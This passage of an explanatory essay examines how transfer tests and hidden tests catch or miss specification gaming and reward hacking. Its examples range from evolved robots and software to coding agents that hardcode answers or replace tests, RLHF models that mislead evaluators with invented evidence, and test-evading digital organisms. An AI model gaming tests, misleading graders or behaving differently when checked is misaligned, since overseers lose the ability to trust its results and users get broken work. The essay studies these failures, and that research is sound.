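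The search then has two objectives, high simulated fitness and high estimated transferability. They often conflict, because the fastest simulated gaits tend to rely on unrealistic effects. The algorithm evolves 40 controllers for 200 generations, looking for good compromises. Every 20 generations, the researchers take the controller that differs most from the rest, test it on the real robot, and use the result to improve the transferability estimates. At the end, they choose the fittest controller whose transferability exceeds a set threshold.

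This took about ten trials on the physical robot. The chosen controllers walked about as far in reality as in simulation, and significantly farther on the real robot than those from any other method tested. One alternative evolved controllers directly on the robot over 20 trials. Another adjusted the best simulated controller on the robot in ten small steps, which helped but left it far behind. The transferability method did not find the best possible gait, which would have covered about 1,500 millimetres, because it sacrificed some speed for a reliable prediction. The researchers report similar results in a second experiment, based on Jakobi's maze.

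Mouret and colleagues argue that an algorithm can learn a simulator's mistakes more easily than a robot's real performance. To predict how far any gait will carry the robot, it would have to rediscover much of mechanics from a handful of trials, whereas a limit on height is enough to reject a simulated robot that leaps implausibly high whenever it hits the ground. The researchers acknowledge that their task was simple, with two numbers to tune and many good solutions. A controller with thousands of adjustable numbers could go wrong in many more ways than ten trials would reveal.

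### Nine methods and a random walk

The largest of these tests on real robots used swarms. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared nine versions of neuro-evolution, which evolves the neural networks that control robots. Some were sophisticated algorithms that adapt their own search or the network's structure. The simplest, EvoStick, kept the best 20 networks in each generation and made 80 altered copies.

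Each method produced controllers for five tasks. In one task, 20 e-pucks (small two-wheeled robots) had to gather on a black patch of floor. In another, they earned a point for every round trip between a food source and a nest. The researchers ran each method ten times per task, with 200,000 simulated trials allowed per run, and obtained 450 neural controllers. They then tested the controllers unaltered on the real swarm. All the methods included the standard precautions of adding noise to the simulator and varying the starting conditions.

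The researchers compared the methods with RandomWalk, a program in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and carries on. Every neuro-evolution method did significantly better than RandomWalk in simulation but only marginally better on the real robots. The small differences between the nine methods also disappeared there, so the simulator results would not have helped anyone choose between them.

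The real robots tended to bunch together against the walls. The simulated robots slid past the walls and each other, probably because the simulator didn't model friction accurately enough. Real e-pucks also differ slightly in their sensors and motors, so their paths were squashed and irregular, unlike the orderly circles of the simulated swarm.

RandomWalk performed about equally well in simulation and reality. Nobody had optimised it, so no search had selected it for the simulator's errors. Hasselmann and colleagues take the result as evidence that the simulator was reasonably faithful and that the neural networks had overfitted it, meaning they had adapted to details with no counterpart in the real world. This fits the equation at the start of this section, because an error that hardly affects an arbitrary controller can dominate the score of one chosen from 200,000 trials. But a random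 walk is an undemanding test of the simulator, because it doesn't need robots to move in formation or respond to one another.

A design method called Chocolate lost much less performance in the move to real robots. It combines six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, with six conditions for switching between them, rather than building arbitrary neural networks. IRIDIA, the researchers' artificial intelligence laboratory in Brussels, describes these building blocks as much coarser than a neural network and hoped they would leave less room for overfitting. Chocolate did about as well as the neural networks in simulation and significantly better on the robots. The researchers credit its smaller range of possible designs. That is plausible, but Chocolate also started with behaviours that people had written, and the experiment did not separate the two advantages.

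### How well does transfer work now?

Robots trained in simulation have since become far more capable, and modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys controllers developed with the help of simulation that walk over difficult terrain, assemble parts and race drones faster than human champions. The paper calls transfer from simulation "very successful", but it also warns that a controller may still do well in simulation by abusing the simulator's inaccuracies, and could then be dangerous to people near the real robot.

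Many current methods resemble the earlier ones. Domain randomisation, one of the most widely used, trains a controller across many versions of the simulator that vary in properties such as mass, lighting and delay, much as Jakobi did. Some versions widen the range automatically as the controller improves. Another recent method combines simulated experience with a little real data and penalises the controller for learning from situations where the two differ, which is close to the idea behind transferability. Designers also commonly penalise large or jerky movements, which rules out some of the behaviour that simulators predict worst.

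It's hard to put a single figure on how often controllers now transfer. Studies often report a success rate, but most also judge their robots by measures specific to the task, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that this can hinder fair comparison. They define the *performance gap* of a controller π as

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |,

where J is the expected total reward, as before, except that later rewards count for less. The gap alone can't identify a good controller, since the random walk in Brussels had almost none. The real score has to be high as well.

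A different statistic, the correlation between controllers' scores in simulation and in reality, measures how useful the simulator is as a guide. If it is near 1, controllers that do better in simulation generally do better in reality too. A correlation near 0 means that progress in simulation predicts little about progress in reality, even if the controllers perform well on average. Developers then have to check most changes on a physical robot, so the simulator saves them little work.

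The simulator doesn't have to be equally accurate everywhere. The survey describes research in which a model that was most accurate around high-scoring behaviour led to better control than one designed to be uniformly accurate. This makes sense if search concentrates on whatever scores well, because errors there do the most damage. But developers can't predict exactly where a search will go. The survey's general recipe still includes a test in the real environment, after which they adjust the simulator and retrain the controller.

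## What does passing or failing a transfer test show?

When engineers load a controller from a simulator onto a real robot, they usually run two checks at once, moving the solution to a new environment and watching what it does there. The two checks can expose different kinds of exploits.

A transfer test compares a solution's measured score in two environments, which shows whether the score depends on where the solution runs. Thompson did this when he loaded his tone discriminator into another corner of the chip and measured its fitness again. Checking whether a high score means the solution achieves what the designers wanted takes a different comparison, between the score and an independent measure of the intended outcome in the same environment. Layzell made this comparison when he connected an oscilloscope to his high-scoring circuits and saw that some of them weren't oscillating.

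If S and V have the same units, such as metres walked, the shortfall on a real robot splits into two parts:

S(sim) − V(real) = [S(sim) − S(real)] + [S(real) − V(real)].

The left bracket is the score lost in the move to reality. The right bracket is the amount by which the score overstates the real result. In the experiment by Mouret and colleagues, the winning gaits covered an average of 883 millimetres less on the real robot than in simulation. Distance was roughly what the researchers wanted, so nearly all of that loss belongs in the left bracket. For Sims's toppling creature, the left bracket would be close to zero and the right one large, so an engineer would notice the problem only by watching the creature fall.

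Environment-bound exploits appear in the left bracket. *Real-affordance exploits* appear in the right bracket because they use something that also exists in the real world, such as a judge who can be fooled or a genuine software flaw. When a system trains where people will use it, the left bracket is zero by definition, but the right bracket may be no smaller.

### When an exploit keeps its score

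Every exploit needs certain conditions, such as the simulator errors that propelled Sims's twitching swimmers. An exploit keeps its score after a transfer if those conditions also hold in the new environment and the same formula calculates the score there. If somebody changes the formula or looks at the outcome directly, the exploit may well fail, but because of the new measure rather than the transfer.

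An exploit can pass a transfer test by recreating the conditions it depends on. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. The fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. On a fresh computer with the files restored, the others would presumably fail, but the one that deleted the files would delete them again and pass.

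Theorists draw a similar line between the two comparisons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) starts from the expected total reward J of a policy, which depends on a reward function and on a transition model, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. The paper defines *model exploitation* by keeping the reward function fixed and changing the transition model from T to T′. It occurs when there are policies π and π′ for which

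J_T(π) > J_T(π′) while J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′).

If T is a simulator and T′ is reality, π scores higher than π′ in the simulator but lower in reality. Reward hacking involves the same reversal, except that the reward function changes and the transition model stays fixed. Comparing scores under two transition models can therefore reveal model exploitation, and comparing a score with an independent measure can reveal reward hacking.

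The paper proves that any case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, given a suitable choice of second reward function, but that not every case of reward hacking can be recast as model exploitation. In its counterexample, training rewards one of an agent's two actions, but the designers wanted the other. A policy that always takes the rewarded action gets the highest possible score but is worthless. Its score doesn't depend on how the world responds, so it would stay perfect in any environment.

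More scores don't help unless somebody knows something about how the score relates to the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a version of this and illustrates it with a robot that observes a high reward when it stands in the shower. That reward may be corrupt, in which case the robot should do something else, such as bake cakes. But the reward for baking cakes could be the corrupt one instead. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell from the observed rewards which one is corrupt.

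Model exploitation can occur even when the simulator is good. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, if policies can vary continuously, any two transition models that rank policies differently will put some pair in opposite orders, apart from trivial models in which every policy does equally well. The reversal can be much larger in longer tasks. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and that the simulator misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability of what happens next. For a task with an effective length of 10 steps, the paper's formula limits any reversal to about 0.8 points each way, out of a possible 10. For 100 steps, the limit is about 50 points out of a possible 100. A simulator that is nearly right at every step therefore leaves plenty of room for environment-bound exploits in a long task.

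### How far can a score be from its purpose?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a reward as hackable if a truly worse policy can get a higher score. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the score counts both the attic and the bedroom, a worse result can never score higher. Moving the robot to a second house with the same three rooms would reveal nothing, because the numbers would be exactly the same.

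Very few scores meet this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions avoid reversals only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any practical score is therefore hackable, so the label doesn't help an engineer decide which scores to worry about. The researchers accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that would never come up in training, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment, a step missing from systems that learn while people are already using them.

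Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to engineering practice. Their definition starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the score to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when training on the score produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this is less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. A policy that earned half its score through a flaw would not count as reward hacking if its true reward was still higher than the base policy's.

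One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a simulated motorway where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The score is the average speed of the traffic, and the true aim is to keep total commuting time low. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. When the researchers trained the autonomous cars on speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so the traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under the base policy. The researchers discovered this in the simulator itself, by measuring commuting time. The exploit doesn't seem to depend on the simulator, since real cars could also block a ramp and raise the average speed.

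They also prove a limit on how much a rising score can guarantee. Let ΔS and ΔV be the improvements in score and in true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations, and let r be the correlation between the two under that policy. Then

ΔV ≥ (1/r) [ΔS − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the new policy has moved away from the situations and actions of the base policy. Suppose that r is 0.8 and the score has risen by three standard deviations. The guarantee of any improvement disappears once χ² reaches 25, which means that what the new policy does is, on average, 26 times as common as it was under the base policy. A check that the score agrees with the outcome for ordinary solutions therefore offers little protection against a very unusual one, wherever it runs.

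### A worked example

Suppose engineers use a transfer test to screen 100 high-scoring solutions trained in a simulator. Seventy are honest, 24 are environment-bound exploits and 6 are real-affordance exploits. The engineers run each solution on the real machine and reject it if its score drops sharply. Honest solutions sometimes fail because the simulator was slightly inaccurate, as simulators have been for many walking robots.

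| Invented example | Number | Chance of failing | Expected to fail | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 15% | 10.5 | 59.5 |
| Environment-bound exploit | 24 | 90% | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| Real-affordance exploit | 6 | 5% | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | | 32.4 | 67.6 |

The test is useful because it reduces the share of exploits from 30 percent of all solutions to 12 percent of those that pass (8.1 of 67.6). But about 70 percent of the exploits that pass are real-affordance exploits, which made up only a fifth of the exploits before the test. Of every 100 solutions, 32.4 fail, and 10.5 of those are honest, so an engineer who treated every failure as a cheat would be wrong about a third of the time.

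A pass is strong evidence against an environment-bound exploit, since it cuts the odds of one, relative to an honest solution, to about an eighth of what they were. It slightly raises the odds of a real-affordance exploit, by a factor of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. This assumes that real-affordance exploits pass more often than honest solutions do, which may not be true in a given case. If real-affordance exploits and honest solutions both failed 15 percent of the time, exploits would still make up 11 percent of passing solutions. The failure rate of environment-bound exploits matters more. If that rate were 60 percent instead of 90, exploits would make up about 20 percent of passing solutions.

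Now suppose the engineers train on the real machine from the start. The 24 environment-bound exploits never arise, because the real machine doesn't have the simulator bugs they depend on. That leaves 6 exploits among 76 solutions, or 8 percent. This is lower than the 12 percent that remained after the transfer test, so the engineers lose nothing by giving up the test.

This assumes that the search finds no new exploits. An optimiser that can't use a simulator bug may make honest improvements instead, or it may find more weaknesses in the real scoring system. If it finds 20 real-affordance exploits beside the 70 honest solutions, exploits make up 22 percent of the total. The two approaches produce equal shares of exploits when that number is between nine and ten.

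Bringing back the transfer test would not help. If the engineers moved all 90 solutions to a second real site and the failure rates stayed the same, 19 of the 20 exploits would pass on average, along with 59.5 of the honest solutions. The share of exploits among the solutions that passed would rise to 24 percent. Losing the transfer test does not necessarily mean more exploits overall, but the ones that remain are the kind it would have missed.

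### False alarms and misses in real tests

In medical imaging, neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 failed a transfer test, and their scores on it still overstated how well they could detect the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained the networks in the same way as several recently published detectors. The positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any consistent difference between the two collections to separate sick patients from healthy ones. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, they lost half their predictive performance.

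The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted visible signs of disease. They checked this because the Spanish patients were classed as positive by a laboratory test, and some may have had no visible signs for any network to find, which could have caused the drop. They also swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image. The networks' predictions shifted accordingly, which confirmed that they relied on the markers.

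Some of the performance that carried over to the outside data was also suspect. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex from the X-rays. Cues like these can help a network score well at a new hospital without detecting any disease in the lungs. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, and warned that a model can pass a test on outside data and still rely on such cues.

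Both kinds of error are easier to count in programming. Developers often let a coding agent see some of a program's tests and hide the rest, so the hidden tests serve as a new environment. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave 154 difficult problems to three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. It hid 30 percent of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest.

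Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. After reading them, the researchers classed seven as reward hacks, for instance because the program contained a list of answers to the visible tests. Three more were heuristics, partial methods that might work on small inputs but return a fixed guess for large ones. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case. Failing a hidden test was therefore a false alarm in 4 of the 14 cases, or 29 percent. Each honest program failed only one hidden test, which suggests that the number of failures also gives some indication of whether a program is an honest attempt.

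The hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, visible and hidden, without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to poorly distributed test cases. They chose the hidden cases at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets were likely to have the same gaps. The true number of misses may be higher, because the researchers examined every flagged solution but only spot-checked the rest.

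Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) likewise caution in *Countdown-Code* that failing hidden tests is not in itself evidence of cheating. They built a task in which S and V are separate and exact. A language model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, and it gets a reward whenever the test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks the expression against the original problem.

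The researchers first trained models on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2 percent of which happened to contain cheating, and then used reinforcement learning. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came to cheat on over 96 percent of problems, almost always by replacing the test with one that accepts anything. Comparing S with V exposed the cheating without any transfer to a new setting.

Khalifa and colleagues then tested the model on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The model cheated in 38 percent of its solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3 percent before any of this training. Another language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. On the new problems, the model cheated by writing the visible answers into its code instead of overriding the test as it had before.

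A circuit or a fixed walking pattern relies on one particular exploit, which works after transfer only if the new environment has the same flaw. But a model that has learned a general tendency to cheat can use any flaw it finds there. Engineers could see its original trick stop working, conclude that the problem was peculiar to the training environment, and deploy a model that still cheats.

### Organisms that stopped replicating during the test

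All of this assumes that a solution behaves in the test as it will in use. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria discovered that it may not. He was studying how digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. The organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study their robustness to harmful mutations separately, so he tried to prevent any mutation from making them replicate faster.

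After every mutation, Ofria's system paused to test the mutant in a separate environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster there than its parent did. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms evolved to respond to those inputs by not replicating, so the test recorded no improvement and they passed. Back in the normal environment, where the inputs were different, they replicated quickly. They didn't need to understand the test, because faster mutants were deleted unless they happened to slow down on those inputs.

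Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal ones, so that the organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Some organisms now performed the tasks only part of the time. An organism that performs a task with probability p skips it during the test with probability 1 − p. The probability that it skips the task in the test and then performs it on a given later occasion is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then benefit from the task.

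Repeating the test would have made this much harder, since an organism that performed the task half the time would skip it in all ten of ten independent tests only about one time in a thousand. Ofria instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any organism as soon as it began to replicate faster than its ancestors.

A transfer test can't select for evasion in this way if engineers run it only once, on a finished solution. Ofria's test ran after every mutation and its results determined which organisms survived, so evolution was also optimising for passing it. The same could happen if engineers repeatedly reject whatever fails on the real machine and return to training. Each round favours solutions that pass, including any that pass only because they behave differently during the test.

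## Which exploits work equally well outside the training environment?

Sims's twitching swimmers needed an arithmetic error that exists only inside a simulator. Other exploits rely on conditions found in factories and offices as well as in training environments: a camera shows an object from only one side, people in a hurry overlook mistakes, computers run out of memory, and a program with permission to delete a file can delete it. There is no particular reason to expect these exploits to fail outside the training environment.

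*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gave language models four training games, each with a loophole that the models often learned to exploit. The loopholes involved compliance that depends on context, scores that stand in for the real goal, tampering with the reward, and models that evaluate themselves. These categories describe flaws in task design. To predict whether an exploit will work outside the training environment, it is more useful to sort exploits by what they rely on and check whether the new environment has it too.

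### A hand in front of the camera

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a method for training an agent on human judgements instead of a written formula. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to get high predicted ratings. In one task, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

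This exploit doesn't need a bug in the simulated physics. A camera turns a point at sideways position x, height y and distance z into a point in the picture at

(f x / z, f y / z),

where f is a constant that depends on the lens. If x, y and z all double, the point lands on the same spot. A hand well in front of an object can therefore line up with it exactly, and only clues such as size and shadow show the gap between them. A physical camera follows the same formula.

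A second camera at the side would show that the hand was only hovering, and a scale would show whether it had lifted anything. The researchers added lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. Moving the hand to a real workshop would not by itself add any of these checks. If the ratings there still relied on one camera, the hovering hand could keep its high score without putting anything in the box. The same weakness matters for physical robots that learn from a classifier of camera images.

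### Judges with three minutes

The people who rated the hand lacked information about depth. People can also approve bad work when they have all the information but lack the time or skill to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes such mistakes more common. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano and colleagues used for the robot hand and that developers now widely use for chatbots.

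The researchers distinguished between the correctness of an answer, the judgement of a human evaluator with limited time, and the automatic score that training maximises. The automatic score imitates human judgements because paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much.

One task was reading comprehension. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a question, chose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on a score learned from human judgements of such arguments, and another on a score learned from people's general preferences between chatbots.

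The other task was to write Python programs, which the researchers checked with an average of 34 tests per problem. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the full set. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

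Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers the model gave before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
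|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training, so the rise in approval came almost entirely from evaluators' mistakes. In the first row, evaluators' error rate on the trained model's answers was worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the comparison fair.

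Evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so the result was not due to laziness. The error rate rose for at least 71 percent of evaluators in each of the three experiments, so a few gullible people did not cause it either. When the researchers trained models on correctness itself, the answers improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed score was responsible. The programming result is the least certain because it rests on ten evaluators and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

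On the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier version's attempt.

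This experiment included something close to a transfer test. The model was trained against an automatic imitation of human judgement, and was then judged by people who had never scored it during training, some of whom wrote new tests for it. The exploit still worked because the imitation and the people had similar weaknesses.

To stop this exploit, evaluators would need more time with the passage, or all 34 tests for a program. In deployment, checking is often less thorough. Wen and colleagues point out that the people who rate chatbots online are often untrained and may spend only a minute on each comparison. A faulty program may eventually crash on a difficult input, but a reader may never discover that a statistic is invented. Products trained on their users' ratings can learn to flatter in the same way.

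Developers who check a few examples themselves can be fooled too, because they are also human. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on their model. A similar detector had been almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

### A move too far away to store

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate course on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament. Lehman and colleagues recount that the students' programs played a version of noughts and crosses on an infinite board, where five in a row wins. Most searched ahead through possible moves. One was an evolved neural network, and the way it encoded moves let it choose squares that were extremely far away.

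Evolution produced a strategy of choosing a very distant square straight away, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

A program that stores every square of a board 100,000 squares wide and high needs 10 billion entries, or 10 gigabytes at one byte each, far more memory than a desktop computer had in 1997. A program that stores only the occupied squares needs a few bytes per move, no matter how far apart the moves are. Against that second program, or a person playing on paper, the network's first move would have wasted a turn.

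The exploit therefore depended on how the opponents' programmers had stored the board. But enlarging a stored board is a natural choice, and other students might well have made it too. Developers often test a game-playing program against unfamiliar opponents to check that it hasn't just adapted to its training partners, but here that test could easily have made the network look like a strong player.

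An exploit that relies on a software flaw still works after deployment until somebody fixes the flaw. A student who saw the crash could have fixed the program before a rematch, and the network would then have needed another way to win. The same is true when software agents with access to real networks find flaws in programs that other people depend on.

### Deleting the right answers

The GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct outputs exploited the scoring itself. Lehman and colleagues write that many perfect solutions suddenly appeared, but the researchers inspected the programs and found them still clearly broken.

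This exploit requires permission to delete the files and a scoring program that treats a missing file as a perfect match. Removing either would stop it, but it would still work if the same scoring system were moved to another computer.

In ordinary use, however, there is usually no file of correct answers for a customer's data, so the deletion earns nothing. The customer still has a broken program, which may try to delete files. If developers keep scoring a system while people use it, and the system can reach the scoring files, the exploit can keep earning points.

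GenProg also found exploits that didn't involve tampering. In one project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time on any normal computer, so it would have the same advantage on another machine, though a user would soon notice that the program never finished.

In another project, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether its output was in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which has no items out of order. That program would pass the same check on any hardware, with any data and in any location. To catch this, the testers would have had to check that the output contained all the original numbers.

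### Why varied training can favour these exploits

Jakobi and Thompson varied the trials to stop solutions from relying on accidents, but this works only for the features that they varied. A solution can rely on a feature that is the same in every trial without lowering its score, even if the designers would rather it didn't.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. Putting the coin in different places would remove that shortcut. But if a person watching through a camera decided whether the agent had collected the coin, the agent could earn the reward in every level by looking as if it had the coin, and moving the coin would not prevent this.

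Several recent works use ideas from evolutionary biology to predict what training will favour. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. Its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring and a bar means an average. A trait spreads if individuals with more of it tend to have more offspring, whether or not the trait is the cause. In reinforcement learning, reward plays a similar role to offspring.

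The paper illustrates this with a simple policy, a table of probabilities for different actions. Only an action's quality affected its reward, but actions also had a second trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, training could not spread it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related formula to predict how the behaviour of a language model changes during reinforcement learning. Each attempt has an advantage, which measures how far its reward is above the average for attempts at the same prompt. In slightly simplified notation, a behaviour's weight in the policy grows in each batch by

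Δθ = k p A,

where p is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, A is their average advantage and k is a constant for the training method. A behaviour therefore spreads faster if it starts out common as well as if it earns more.

The formula shows how variety in training environments can help an exploit that works everywhere. Suppose a local trick works in only one environment and appears in 10 percent of attempts there, while a general trick works in every environment but appears in only 0.1 percent of attempts. Both give the same advantage when they work. If training uses only the local trick's environment, that trick initially gains weight 100 times as fast as the general one. If the same number of attempts is spread evenly across 1,000 environments, the local trick appears in only 0.01 percent of all attempts, and the general trick gains weight ten times as fast.

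This calculation assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others, and it describes only the start of training. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar result for reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of just repeating behaviour that has earned it. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training. The boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, as the calculation would suggest.

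Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, described in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that researchers can compare and test. The team checked the framework on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

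Honest skills can work across environments too. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one reader pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. If the scoring is accurate everywhere, training on varied environments should favour a general ability to do the tasks. But if all the environments share a weakness, such as judges who don't have time to check, an exploit of that weakness will also work in all of them, and it may be easier to learn than the tasks themselves.

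Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning pushes models towards whatever their grader wants. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This supports the idea that reward-seeking grows during training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

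A general exploit may still depend on a visible grader. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic in August 2026. They trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training environments they could find, with many flawed tasks. The model then cheated on other graded tasks. On tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it normally refused by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

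Deployment may remove the condition that triggers this model's cheating if ordinary users never mention a grade, but the condition remains when the model works on tasks with automatic tests, as coding agents often do.

The best current models rarely cheat when they get the chance. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan found a cheating rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models from several other companies had rates above 10 percent. Gray Swan warns that agents get such opportunities many times a day in ordinary work. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 100 independent opportunities would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

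Penalising the cheating that developers catch can have an effect similar to variety, since it removes only the exploits they can detect. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that models sometimes respond to such penalties by cheating more cleverly.

### Every exploit fails somewhere

One could object that all these exploits are brittle. Whether a hand is holding an object should not depend on where the camera is, but moving the camera to one side would reveal that the hand is only hovering. A noughts-and-crosses player should not depend on how its opponent stores the board. Every exploit relies on some condition that a genuine solution could do without, so some change would always defeat it.

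Robustness to a change only benefits a solution's users if the change happens. Thompson's tone discriminator began to make errors at 43 °C, a temperature that a chip could easily reach in a hot machine. A solution that depends on a camera's angle may work for years if the camera is fixed to a factory wall. Both solutions are brittle, but only the discriminator is likely to fail in normal use.

Whether an exploit is environment-bound therefore depends on where people use the system. NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players train robots that evolved during play. Players could build walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the game engine. The wiggle would be useless to a physical robot. But these robots would only be used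 in the game, so the bug was also part of their deployment environment, and the wiggle would have kept working if the developers had not fixed the bug.

Some changes do happen in use, but so rarely that a test is unlikely to include them. Suppose that a program gives a wrong answer on one input in a thousand, and that an engineer tries it on 60 inputs chosen at random from ordinary use. The chance that the engineer sees a failure is

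1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 6%.

Over 10,000 uses, a failure is almost certain. The trained programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment could cause trouble this way, because they passed the simple tests people wrote but failed on inputs nobody had tried.

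## What goes wrong when robots learn on physical hardware?

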